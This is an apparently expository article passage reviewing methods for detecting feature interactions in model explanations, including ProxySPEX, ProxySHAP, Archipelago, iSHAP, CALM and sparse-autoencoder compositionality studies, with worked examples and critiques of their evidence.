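The conversion in the third step starts at the leaves and works upwards. At each split on a feature, the two branches below already have parity weights. For each group of features, the new weight is half the sum of the group's weights in the two branches. Half the difference, masked minus kept, is the weight of the same group with the split feature added. In the toy tree, the outputs average −0.3 when "never" is masked and +0.05 when it is kept. Half the sum is −0.125, the constant, and half the difference is −0.175, the parity weight of "never". A tree with d levels of splits can produce up to about 4ᵈ weights, or 1,024 for five levels.

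### Are large interactions built on smaller ones?

A greedy tree finds a pair of features easily only if splitting on one of them alone already improves the fit. ProxySPEX therefore relies on hierarchy, the assumption that a group with a large parity weight has smaller subgroups with large weights too. Butler and colleagues use the Direct Subset Rate to measure how well this assumption holds. For each of the k groups with the largest parity weights, they form every subgroup that leaves out one feature and calculate the share of these subgroups that are also among the k. The rate is the average of these shares.

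For example, suppose the four largest weights belong to the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The empty group counts as 1 by convention. {1} and {2} also count as 1, because removing their only feature leaves the empty group, which is on the list. {1, 3} counts as ½, because the list includes {1} but not {3}. The rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4 = 7/8.

To measure the rate in real models, they took 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task and ran SPEX until its explanations had an R² above 0.9. The rate was above 80% for every list length they tried.

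A high rate is less impressive than it sounds, because a feature on its own always scores 1 if the constant is on the list. A list with the constant, 79 single features and 20 pairs would score 80% even if none of the pairs' members were on it. A more convincing measure is the share of groups that one can build up one feature at a time, with every intermediate group also on the list. This would also be 80% in the example, but Butler and colleagues found that it was nearly 100%. The strictest measure, which requires every subgroup to be on the list, was lower and fell as the list grew.

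Hierarchy is also a weaker assumption than it seems. A single AND of k features, written as a sum of parities, has weights of equal size on all subgroups of those features, so it is perfectly hierarchical even if no feature has an effect alone. The same is true of an OR, except that its constant term is larger. Still, the measurements cover only two tasks and only the groups SPEX could find, and SPEX often misses groups of more than five features.

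### Fewer queries and about 200 terms

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four data sets:

| Data set | Features per input | Inputs | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sentiment* | 256–512 words | 20 | DistilBERT |
| *HotpotQA* | 64–128 sentences | 50 | Llama |
| *DROP* | 256–512 words | 50 | Llama |
| *MS-COCO* | 60–85 image patches and caption words | 50 | CLIP, which matches images with captions |

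(They list Llama models with 8 billion parameters in the main text, but one with 3 billion in the appendix.)

Faithfulness was measured as R² on 1,000 new masks for each input. On average, ProxySPEX was about 15–25% more faithful than a LASSO with one score per feature, depending on the number of masks. As the number of masks grew, the LASSO stopped improving, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. We would expect this if the difference comes from interactions, since extra data can't help a model capture interactions it has no terms for. In the removal test, taking out the features ProxySPEX picked changed the output over 20% more than taking out those the LASSO picked.

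The tenfold reduction in queries relative to SPEX comes from a direct comparison on only the film reviews and the captioned images. Running time fell by less, about threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the images, because fitting the trees also takes time. The reduction in time should be closer to tenfold for a large model, where queries take most of the time.

About 200 parity weights were as faithful as all the weights extracted from the trees, again for reviews and captioned images. The reviews have more words than that, so an explanation with interactions doesn't have to be longer than one that scores every word. But 200 terms are still far more than anyone can relate to one another.

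### Exact scores from the trees

ProxySPEX discards small weights partly because deep trees produce so many of them. In 2026, Thies and colleagues introduced ProxySHAP, which avoids this by calculating an interaction index straight from the leaves. Suppose a leaf with output c requires r features to be kept and l to be masked. Take a group T of t features that are all on the path to this leaf, with u of them among the masked ones. The leaf then adds c·λ to the group's score, where

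λ = Σ (−1)^(i + u) C(l − u, i) q(i + u + r), summed over i from 0 to l − u,

and q(a) is the share of an AND term on a features that the index gives to T.

The formula is fast because AND terms of the same size contribute the same amount, apart from their sign. With ten masked features, it adds at most eleven numbers instead of 1,024. In the toy tree, the three paths with non-zero outputs add −0.2, +0.3 and +0.25 to the score for "never", for a total of 0.35. This matches the Shapley value calculated earlier from the two orders.

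The time needed for each group grows only in proportion to the size of the trees. On nine data sets, Thies and colleagues found that this method was from two to more than 10,000 times faster than going through parity weights. The exception was triples in three-level trees, where using parity weights was sometimes slightly faster.

### Correcting the proxy's errors

The exact score for a proxy can still be wrong for the network. ProxySHAP can correct it, because the score for a sum of two models is the sum of their scores:

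score for the network = score for the proxy + score for the proxy's errors.

The trees give the first part exactly. To estimate the second, Thies and colleagues take the proxy's error on each mask they have already run, multiply it by a weight that depends on the index, and average the results. If they ran every mask, the corrected score would be exact even if the trees fitted badly.

With a sample of m masks, the correction adds noise. For Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2, the upper bound on its variance mentioned earlier is proportional to n^(k − 1)/m. The bound grows quickly because the index depends heavily on a few masks that are almost never drawn, such as the one that keeps only the group. With 100 features and every mask size equally likely, each draw has about a one in 500,000 chance of producing the mask that keeps only a given pair. When that mask is drawn, the estimator multiplies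 the error on that mask by about 5,000. For a triple, the chance is about one in 16 million and the multiplier is about 167,000.

Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. For longer inputs, they recommend it only when m is much larger than n^(k − 1). With 100 features, that means far more than 100 masks for pairs and far more than 10,000 for triples. Meeting the condition for pairs may not be enough, since for medium-sized inputs they saw a benefit only above 10,000 masks. In their tests on tabular data, the correction could improve pair scores with up to 90 features, but it made triple scores worse with more than 30, even with many masks. The bound is only a guide, because it assumes that the proxy doesn't depend on the masks used to correct it. In practice, they fit and correct the proxy with the same masks, because splitting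 the masks gave worse results.

The correction also makes the explanation dense, because it gives non-zero scores to nearly every group, not just those that share a path. Someone who wants a short list would have to prune the corrected scores.

### Results on 54 data sets

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with other methods on 54 data sets of tables, images, text, molecules and synthetic functions. For inputs with up to 25 features, they calculated the true scores by running the model on every mask. For most larger inputs, they used models whose structure gives the true scores directly. ProxySHAP usually had a lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes had a lower error for pairs when there were about 30 features and many masks.

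No true scores were available for CLIP, so a test on 200 captioned images measured how well the estimated scores ranked features by their effect on the output. For the same computing time, ProxySHAP gave better results than ProxySPEX or a regression designed for the task. The correction made ProxySHAP about ten times slower without improving the scores.

The results on tables with more than 25 features probably overstate ProxySHAP's advantage over KernelSHAP-IQ. The model being explained was a set of boosted trees, which ProxySHAP's own boosted trees should be able to imitate easily. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on neural networks and synthetic functions.

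The comparison with ProxySPEX also needs care, because Thies and colleagues left ProxySPEX at its default settings so that both methods would use the same trees. The settings can matter a great deal. On two tables with more than 1,600 features, ProxySHAP did much better with 2,000 shallow trees than with the default 100 deeper ones, although ProxySPEX didn't benefit from the same change.

In these tests, ProxySPEX kept just enough parity weights to account for 95% of the sum of all the squared weights. Dropping the rest hardly affects predictions on random masks, but the dropped weights can matter to a Shapley interaction score, which adds up many parity weights. ProxySHAP is therefore better for accurate index scores, while ProxySPEX is still a reasonable way to get a short list that predicts the network's outputs.

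### Interactions that leave no trace

Both methods depend on greedy trees, which can miss a pure interaction. Suppose a model returns 1 when a mask keeps exactly one of two features, and 0 otherwise. The model returns 1 for half of the random masks that keep the first feature and for half of those that remove it. The same is true of the second feature, so splitting on either feature alone doesn't reduce the error, although splitting on both would eliminate it.

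If the input also has features that do nothing, some will look slightly useful by chance. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) gives a theorem showing that a greedy tree picks an irrelevant feature first on data of this kind. Looking two questions ahead solves the problem, but with 100 features this requires considering 4,950 pairs at the first step alone.

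More data helps surprisingly little. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, prove that for any δ between 0 and 1, a greedy tree's expected error on this function is at least 1 − δ of the variance if the number of samples is no more than

2^(δ(n − 1)/2 − 2).

With 100 features, ProxySPEX uses at most about 5,300 masks. With that many, a single greedy tree would leave at least 71% of the variance unexplained, and that lower bound falls below 50% only with more than seven million masks. By contrast, Butler and colleagues cite the same work for a proof that trees can learn "staircase" functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term multiplies the previous one by a new feature.

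Boosting gives more chances to find a pure pair by luck. Once a tree has split on one member by accident, splitting on the other becomes useful. If every uninformative split picks one of 100 features at random, 2% of them will hit a member of the pair. For a parity term on five features, however, the tree has to split on four of them along the same path before the fifth becomes useful. Four random splits in a row would do this about once in 784,000 tries. Butler and colleagues tested a synthetic function made only of ten parity terms of order five and confirmed that boosted trees did badly on it. SPEX doesn't have this problem because it identifies each group from that group's own pattern of signs, without relying on smaller groups.

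Another remedy is to include every pair as a candidate from the start. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) simulated a system with 64 components and four effects, one of them a pure pair. Methods without pair terms had an R² below 0.5 on new measurements, even with plenty of data. A sparse regression with a column for each of the 2,016 pairs recovered the interactions from 64 to 72 measurements. This works well for pairs among 64 components, but longer inputs or larger groups soon require too many columns to be practical.

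Changing how often the masks keep each feature can also help. If the probability is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the model above returns 1 for 40% of the masks that keep the first feature and 60% of those that remove it, a difference that a greedy tree can detect. This doesn't work for every function, though, because *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) constructs other functions on which greedy trees fail even after small random changes to the input probabilities.

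### How often do pure interactions matter?

The same 2021 paper acknowledges that real data may not resemble such functions, and the evidence from networks mostly supports this. In the film reviews and captioned images, almost every large interaction that SPEX found had a chain of smaller ones leading up to it. SPEX could have found pure interactions of up to five features there, so their near absence is evidence that they are rare in these tasks. ProxySPEX also matched SPEX on those tasks, which would have been unlikely if pure interactions had caused much of the variation.

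The many tests of ProxySHAP provide only limited evidence that it can find pure pairs. For networks with up to 25 features, Thies and colleagues knew the true scores, so they would have counted a missed pure pair as an error. But with so few features, a tree can easily find such a pair by accident. For longer inputs, their synthetic functions were sums of AND terms, which leave lower-order traces, unlike pure pairs.

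Nobody has reported the Direct Subset Rate for arithmetic or computer code, where pure interactions seem most likely. For example, changing the sign of one of two numbers reverses the sign of their product, but changing both signs leaves it the same. ProxySPEX beat the LASSO on *DROP*, which requires some counting and adding, but it could have done so while missing every pure interaction.

An analyst can partly check whether the trees have missed a pure interaction by testing the proxy on new masks. If the missed interaction accounts for much of the variation, R² will be low. A low R² can also result from too few masks or from many small terms, so running SPEX on a few of the same inputs would help identify the cause. A pure interaction with a small weight would barely affect R², and neither the trees nor the test would reveal it.

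## Can interactions be screened for, or limited when the model is built?

ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP need only a network's outputs. Researchers who can see its weights can also screen them for likely interactions, and those who train their own model can limit it to a few interactions.

### Reading candidates from the weights

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) introduced Neural Interaction Detection (NID) for feedforward networks, in which each layer feeds only into the next. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the features and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Two features can interact only if some unit depends on both, since otherwise the network just adds their effects.

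NID scores a group of features at each first-layer unit:

strength = influence of the unit × smallest absolute weight in the group.

To get a unit's influence, we multiply the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and add up the products. Suppose a unit has an influence of 2 and weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 on three features. The first two features get a strength of 1.4, but all three together get only 0.2, because the third barely affects the unit.

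At each unit, NID considers only the two features with the largest weights, then the three with the largest weights, and so on. It adds up each group's strengths across units. With 30 features and 140 first-layer units, it ranks at most 4,060 of the roughly one billion possible groups, and it needs no masked inputs.

To decide how many groups to keep, Tsang and colleagues trained a second model that sums small networks, one for each feature and one for each top-ranked group. They added groups until this model predicted new data as well as the original network.

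| Task | Features | Groups kept (median) | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Hourly bike rentals | 12 | 12 | 4.7 |
| Higgs boson detection | 30 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Letter recognition | 16 | 1 | 16 |

Models built from these groups recovered 98–101% of the full network's advantage over a model without interactions. That percentage had to be high because the researchers stopped only when the model matched the full network, so the number of groups is more informative. Two pairs were enough for house prices. For letters, the single group contains all 16 features, so the model built from it is another unrestricted network.

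On ten artificial formulas, NID ranked a true pair above a false one about 92% of the time on average. Additive Groves, a much slower method that trains models with and without each interaction, scored 87%. But large weights don't guarantee an interaction. If two features range from −1 to 1, the sum inside ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 10) is always positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the unit only adds the features, yet NID still gives the pair a positive score. Tsang and colleagues also report that NID has difficulty with overlapping pairs, as in x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. Because the scores describe the whole network, they don't show whether a pair matters for a particular input.

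### Testing pairs on one input

Second derivatives can test whether two features interact at a particular input. The features interact if the output's rate of change with one depends on the other. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) introduced Integrated Hessians in *Explaining Explanations*. The method adds up these derivatives along a path from the baseline to the input, and they describe it as not limited to any class of neural network. However, a ReLU network consists of straight pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and Tsang and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that derivative tests don't apply to such networks. An analyst can replace the corners between the pieces with smooth curves, but this changes the network slightly.

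*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces Archipelago, which doesn't use derivatives. For each pair of features, Archipelago applies the four-measurement formula twice, once with all the other features kept and once with all of them masked, and averages the squared results. In the model that needs two of its three features, the Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices average −1 and +1 to zero, but Archipelago gives the pair a score of 1 because it squares them first.

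Testing every pair of n features takes n² + n + 2 queries. For 100 features, that is 10,102 queries, about a third of what SPEX uses. For 1,000 features, it is about a million, compared with 43,008 for SPEX.

Checking only two contexts can miss interactions. Suppose a model returns 1 when at least three of its five features are present. With the other three features masked, a pair's joint effect is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0, and with all three kept it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so Archipelago would find no interactions in this model. Tsang and colleagues assume that large interactions rarely depend on such a mixture of kept and masked features. In tests on BERT and an image classifier, the list of top pairs changed much less once they included both contexts.

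Archipelago then merges pairs that share a feature. If "never" interacts with "fails" and "fails" with "impress", the three words become one group. Merging keeps the explanation short, but it turns a chain of three pairs into a group of four features even if the model never combines more than two at once. Researchers can also choose the number of groups. *H-Sets* (2026), which searches for interacting sets in image classifiers, fixed it at five for both its own method and Archipelago.

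Archipelago scores each group by taking the model's output when everything else is masked and subtracting the output when the whole input is masked. "Never fails" would get +0.5, which includes the two words' separate effects, rather than 1.5, which is their interaction alone. Among the highest and lowest tenth of scores, the correlation with people's ratings of phrases was 0.84, compared with 0.29 for the Shapley-Taylor index. The comparison favours Archipelago because people rated how positive a phrase was, while the Shapley-Taylor index measures how its words interact.

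### Splitting the features into groups

Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, developed iSHAP, which puts every feature into exactly one group. It looks for the grouping that minimises

(v(all features) − Σ v(G))² + λ Σ |G|(|G| − 1)/2,

where both sums run over the groups G, and v(none) is set to zero. The first part is the error from adding up what the groups do separately. The second counts the pairs of features that share a group and charges λ for each. Keeping "never" and "fails" apart gives an error of (0.5 + 1.0)² = 2.25, while joining them gives no error but costs λ, so iSHAP joins them if λ is below 2.25.

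Ten features allow 115,975 groupings, and twenty allow about 52 trillion. iSHAP therefore tests every pair first:

1. Draw random masks, with a coin toss for each feature, and run the model on them.
2. For each pair, sort the outputs into four piles: both features kept, only the first, only the second, or neither.
3. Put the four averages into the four-measurement formula, and use Welch's t-test to check whether the result differs from zero by more than chance would explain.
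4. If it does, link the two features.

All the pairs share the same model runs. Features can join the same group only if a chain of links connects them. The exact search tries every grouping that meets this condition, while the greedy search starts with single features and repeatedly makes the merge that lowers the total most. Finally, iSHAP calculates Shapley values with the groups as players, so the groups' scores add up to the prediction.

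For a pair, the test checks whether the Banzhaf index is zero. It can find a pure pair, which greedy trees may miss, but it can't find the interactions in the two-of-three model, where the index is zero. At the 1% significance level that Xu and colleagues used in their simulations, it would also flag about 50 of the 4,950 pairs among 100 features by chance.

A bigger weakness is that the error term uses only the full input. If one pair has an interaction of +1 and another has −1, they cancel, and single features reproduce the output exactly. iSHAP would leave all four features separate, although its links might still reveal the pairs.

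Xu and colleagues compared iSHAP with NSHAP, which scores every subset of features. For one prediction of bike rentals with ten features, NSHAP produced 751 non-zero scores. On artificial models with known groups, iSHAP recovered the groups more accurately than NSHAP for up to ten features, the most that NSHAP could handle in ten minutes per explanation. Greedy search did almost as well as exact search. The pairwise test made both searches faster and more accurate, raising the accuracy score by 47% for greedy search and 20% for exact search. However, every artificial model was a sum over separate groups, which is the structure iSHAP assumes.

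They also tested the explanations on new inputs, each made by mixing two rows from a real table. On credit data, iSHAP's predictions had an R² of 0.9, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for SHAP, NSHAP and LIME. But they excluded mixtures that split one of iSHAP's groups between the two rows. iSHAP gives a group only one score, so it can't predict what happens when part of the group changes.

The explanations are short. For a 55-year-old COVID-19 patient, iSHAP divided nine features into six groups in under a second, while NSHAP took 30 minutes. In SHAP's explanation, the patient's high blood pressure improved the odds of survival. iSHAP grouped it with age and diabetes, and Xu and colleagues think this is because high blood pressure and diabetes did less harm at 55 than in the other patients, who were mostly older.

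### Building a model with few interactions

GA2M, which Yin Lou and colleagues introduced in 2013, adds selected pairs to the one-feature curves of a generalized additive model:

output = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

It ranks candidate pairs by how much each reduces the remaining error, then adds them greedily. Explainable Boosting Machines build the curves, and optionally the pair terms, from many small trees. Readers can see every term of such a model without choosing masks or a baseline. But each pair term is a heatmap, so ten pairs hold far more information than ten AND weights.

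*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (CALM, 2026) replaces the heatmaps with extra curves. In its model of bike rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. The 8 a.m. value adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. CALM first trains unrestricted boosted trees. It then looks for conditions under which a feature's effect hardly depends on the other features, and keeps those that help a sum of curves match the trees.

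On 24 data sets, CALM added about eight curves to the additive model on average, while an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) with pairwise interactions used about 15 heatmaps. CALM was clearly more accurate than the EBM without interactions on 11 data sets and never clearly less accurate. It was clearly less accurate than the EBM with interactions on 11 data sets and clearly more accurate on one.

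Allowing more conditions per curve brought CALM closer to the unrestricted trees. These figures are medians for the 12 data sets with a numerical outcome on which the trees beat the additive model:

| Most conditions per curve | Interactions used | Share of the accuracy gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 37% |
| 3 | 9.6 | 49% |

About ten interactions therefore closed only half the gap. The other half might come from more interactions or from effects that a few curves can't represent.

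CALM's curves seem easier to read than GA2M's heatmaps. Twenty-five people answered 54% of questions about the hour correctly with CALM and 34% with GA2M, though the researchers didn't balance the order in which people saw the two. But CALM's curve for the hour doesn't show the full effect of changing the hour. Moving it from 6 to 7 also switches the model to different curves for temperature and year, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals.

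*Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) allows larger groups. Its method, SIAN, partially trains an ordinary network and uses it to score possible interactions. Like ProxySPEX, SIAN relies on hierarchy and considers a larger group only if smaller groups inside it have already scored well, so it can also miss pure interactions. It then trains a new model with a separate small network for each selected group.

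### The smallest set that guarantees a prediction

Refaeli and colleagues study models of this form under the name any-order neural additive models:

F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T),

where each f_T is a small network that sees only the features in group T. The smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction tells us which features settle it, but not how they interact.

To find the smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction, we have to ask whether fixing some set of a given size keeps the prediction the same for every allowed setting of the other features. Computer scientists call the class of such two-step questions Σ₂ᵖ. Answering the hardest of them would probably take exponentially many calls, even to a solver for NP problems, which are already hard.

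Refaeli and colleagues argue that the search is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even when no group exceeds a fixed size, but their proof has a gap. It starts from a logical formula in which one clause contains every variable, but it also limits every clause to a fixed length. This limits the number of variables to that same length, and problems that small are easy. The theorem is still true, and a different argument proves it for groups of at most three.

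Take a formula that is true when at least one of its clauses is true, where each clause has three conditions on yes-or-no variables. One player sets N of the variables, then an opponent sets the rest. Deciding whether the first player can make the formula true whatever the opponent does is a standard Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem. We can turn it into a question about explanations:

- Each of the first player's variables becomes two features, one for "yes" and one for "no", both equal to 1 in the input. Each of the opponent's variables becomes one feature.
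- The score starts at −½ and rises by 1 for each true clause. An extra clause, true when both features of the first variable are 1, makes the input's own score positive.
- A large penalty applies whenever both features of a variable are 0.

A set of N features can guarantee a positive score only if it fixes one feature from each pair, because otherwise the penalty could apply. That uses all N features, so the set chooses "yes" or "no" for each of the first player's variables and leaves the opponent's variables free. Setting an unfixed "yes" or "no" feature to 1 can only make more clauses true, so the worst case is when all the unfixed ones are 0. Some set of N features therefore guarantees a positive score exactly when the first player can win.

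### Two cases where the search is manageable

The difficulty comes from groups that share features. Refaeli and colleagues avoid it by requiring a stronger guarantee, which must hold even if a free feature takes different values in different groups. In one of their examples, two groups share a feature that can be 0 or 1. At one value the first group contributes −2 and the second contributes 3, and at the other value these are swapped, so the total is always 1. If the feature could take a different value in each group, both could contribute −2, for a total of −4. A set of features that meets the stronger guarantee always meets the original one too, but the stronger guarantee can require more features than necessary.

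Each group's worst loss can now be calculated separately, and a set is sufficient if these losses add up to no more than the size of the original score. A program called a verifier calculates upper and lower limits for each loss. An optimiser then finds the smallest sufficient set using the upper limits and the smallest using the lower limits, and the method narrows the limits until the two sets are the same size. The number of rounds grows only linearly with the size of the model, though each round still involves NP-hard problems.

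In the second case, the model is sparse enough that no stronger guarantee is needed. The method merges all groups connected by shared features. No two merged groups share a feature, so private copies of a feature can't differ and the answer is the true minimum. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest merged group. A model with only 19 pairs would not be sparse in this sense if the pairs linked twenty features in a chain, because they would all merge into one group.

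Refaeli and colleagues tested both versions on nine tabular datasets. Free features could vary by 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation for continuous features. For comparison, they also ran two greedy searches, which removed features one at a time as long as the verifier could still certify the prediction. Each cell gives the new method's result, then the better greedy result. Sizes are average percentages of the features, and times are average seconds per input.

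| Data set (features) | All pairs, size | All pairs, time | Sparse, size | Sparse, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (14) | 25.7 / 45.2 | 63 / 2,200 | 19.5 / 23.7 | 867 / 1,070 |
| Bike Sharing (12) | 33.5 / 36.3 | 61 / 1,137 | 23.5 / 29.1 | 243 / 582 |
| Breast Cancer (30) | 4.0 / 2.7 | 127 / 3,082 | 1.6 / 1.7 | 46 / 166 |
| California Housing (8) | 19.7 / 16.0 | 72 / 18 | 15.7 / 15.8 | 50 / 10 |
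| COMPAS (13) | 50.6 / 39.9 | 26 / 1,806 | 19.7 / 23.7 | 40 / 168 |
| Diabetes (8) | 10.2 / 9.8 | 38 / 142 | 8.8 / 9.7 | 69 / 59 |
| German Credit (20) | 64.9 / 73.9 | 137 / 3,550 | 31.3 / 54.8 | 216 / 1,620 |
| Heart Disease (13) | 29.1 / 27.1 | 131 / 2,766 | 18.9 / 24.5 | 183 / 921 |
| HELOC (22) | 38.4 / 72.0 | 910 / 3,596 | 21.1 / 55.2 | 710 / 2,991 |

In the sparse models, the new method's sets were the smallest on average for every data set, though sometimes only slightly, and it was faster on seven data sets. With all pairs allowed, it found smaller sets on only four data sets because of the stronger guarantee, but it was faster on eight. Some of the averages for greedy searches may come from searches that didn't finish. On German Credit with all pairs allowed, one greedy search finished for only 4 of 200 inputs.

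Some of the sets are too small to explain much. The breast cancer sets averaged 1.6% of the 30 features, or about half a feature, so for many inputs the smallest set was empty. An empty set means that no change within the range could alter the prediction, but a doctor can't learn from it which findings led to the prediction. When the continuous features could take any value seen in the training data, the average set for heart disease grew from about four of the 13 features to eight.

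Explanations take much longer to compute when the model allows higher-order interactions. On Bike Sharing, sparse models of order two, three and four were 91.6%, 91.8% and 93.0% accurate. The average time per explanation rose from 243 seconds at order two to 914 at order three. At order four, only 32% of the inputs had a usable explanation within the one-hour limit.

### A different model, or an explanation of the original?

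A built-in limit makes the explanation exact, since the listed terms are the whole model. If that model makes the decisions and is accurate enough, there is little reason to train an unrestricted network and explain it afterwards. The loss of accuracy can be small. Refaeli and colleagues used SIAN to turn two medical networks into sparse additive models, and accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% for diabetes and from 86.9% to 83.6% for heart disease. The test sets had 154 and 61 patients, so these drops amount to only four more errors for diabetes and two for heart disease. The loss can also be considerable. CALM was clearly less accurate than the unrestricted trees on most of the data sets with a numerical outcome.

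If the original network keeps making the decisions, the additive model is only a proxy. Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual patients, or agree for different reasons. Refaeli and colleagues compared accuracy but didn't report how often the two kinds of model gave the same patient the same prediction. A guarantee about the additive model therefore may not hold for the network, and an analyst would have to check how faithful the additive model is to the network, as with any other proxy.

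Most tests of built-in limits also used tables with at most a few dozen features, and none used long texts. For an existing language model, screening or masking is still the practical choice. Archipelago can check the pairs in a short prompt, but SPEX and ProxySPEX need far fewer queries for a text of a thousand words.

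## Can the same approach explain the parts inside a network?

An analyst can apply the masking methods to anything that can be switched off, not just words or image patches, as long as there is a number to measure afterwards. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX, which extracts interactions from boosted trees, to the attention heads in a language model and to an image classifier's training images.

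### Attention heads

An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Butler and colleagues studied three groups of three layers, from the start, middle and end of the network, so each group had 96 heads. Each mask set the output of some heads to zero and scaled up the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history from the MMLU benchmark. For each group, they ran the model with 5,000 random masks, fitted the trees, and searched for the set of heads of a given size with the highest predicted accuracy.

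They then removed the other heads and tested the smaller model on the remaining 111 questions. The model was more accurate with the heads ProxySPEX chose than with those chosen by a LASSO with one score per head, or with the best of 5,000 random sets. This held for all three groups of layers and all three set sizes. Butler and colleagues add in their blog post that removing heads can improve the model's performance on the task. Each test question is worth 0.9 percentage points, so small gaps could be luck. The consistent ranking is somewhat reassuring, although all nine comparisons used the same questions.

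In the first three layers, the effects of the heads mostly added up. Interactions mattered more in the later layers, and most of their contribution came from heads in the same layer. This is surprising because heads in the same layer can't receive each other's output, and the 96 heads form only 1,488 pairs within layers, compared with 3,072 across layers. The scaling may be part of the reason, since it makes each head's contribution depend on how many others in its layer the mask keeps. But the researchers scaled the early layers in the same way, so the scaling doesn't explain why interactions mattered more in later layers.

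### Training images

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, 50,000 of them for training. Each training image is a feature, and a mask determines which images a network is trained on, so each query requires training a new network. The value function is the network's score for the correct category of a test image minus its highest score for a wrong one. Butler and colleagues used 300,000 networks that Ilyas and colleagues had already trained, each on a random half of the images. The same networks can be used to explain every test image, whereas masked versions of one prompt don't help to explain another.

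Butler and colleagues analysed 60 test images for two kinds of interaction between training images. Training images are synergistic if their joint influence is greater than the sum of their separate influences, and redundant if it is smaller, as with near-duplicates. For one picture of a car, the synergistic images were a low sports car, a boxy yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle with a horizontal stripe. For a picture of a horse, images of dogs with similar outlines were redundant.

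These examples are plausible but weak evidence. Butler and colleagues measured the groups by their AND weights, which describe what a group does when everything else is masked. For a pair, that would mean a network trained on only two photographs, but every real network was trained on about 25,000, so the trees had to extrapolate a long way. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is a heuristic. For one frog, larger interactions affected the weight, so redundant pictures of birds were classed as synergistic. The Banzhaf index, which averages over random halves of the training set, would have suited the data better. Butler and colleagues also don't report retraining a network without one of these groups to see whether the prediction changed as expected.

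### Learned features

Heads and neurons are convenient units because the network's design already defines them, but they may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains that language models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. Words have a similar problem. If an explanation gives a high score to "Socrates" in a logical argument, the model may be responding to the name, its role in the argument or just the capital letter.

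A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find better units. It rewrites an activation, meaning the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, as a sum of a few learned features:

activation ≈ b + Σ zᵢ dᵢ.

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is a fixed direction for learned feature i, and zᵢ is how active that feature is. For GPT-2 Small, activations of 768 numbers might be described using 16,384 learned features, of which about 64 are active at a time. Researchers usually name a learned feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

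"Sparse" here means that few learned features are active at once, but those features may still have many interactions. The activation is a sum of learned features, but later layers are nonlinear, so the features' effects on the output may not be additive.

Learned features can also be hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features contributing most to the activations were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. The ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the total activity on an input in the median autoencoder, and over 30% in some.

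### How nearly do their effects add up?

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured this directly in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active learned features at one layer and one position in the text. They subtracted random subsets of these features from the activation, left the rest of it unchanged, and ran the remainder of the network. The value function was a score such as the model's preference for the correct form of a verb over the wrong one.

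Their additivity residual, SARᵣ, is the share of the variation across masks that the best explanation with terms of order up to r fails to reproduce. It equals 1 − R² for that explanation. If a coin toss decides whether to keep each feature, it can be written in parity weights as

SARᵣ = Σ F(T)² over groups of more than r features / Σ F(T)² over all non-empty groups.

For "never" and "fails", SAR₁ is about 0.80 and SAR₂ is zero.

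The residual also limits how badly the explanation can rank masks. If the explanation puts two masks in the wrong order, its error on the difference between them must be at least as large as the true difference. Ma and colleagues define the ordering error as the share of all squared differences between masks that comes from wrongly ordered pairs, and prove that it is at most SARᵣ. A large residual can still occur with a fairly good ranking. In the toy pair, the best explanation with one score per word wrongly ranks the fully masked phrase below each single word, but its ordering error is only 0.18.

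The experiments covered six behaviours, such as copying a name and recalling a fact, at one layer in each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so one score per learned feature typically explained about 92–98% of the variation. Adding scores for pairs of features still improved the predictions in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. On new masks, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the pairs with the same number of randomly chosen triples gave worse results, so the improvement wasn't just due to having more terms.

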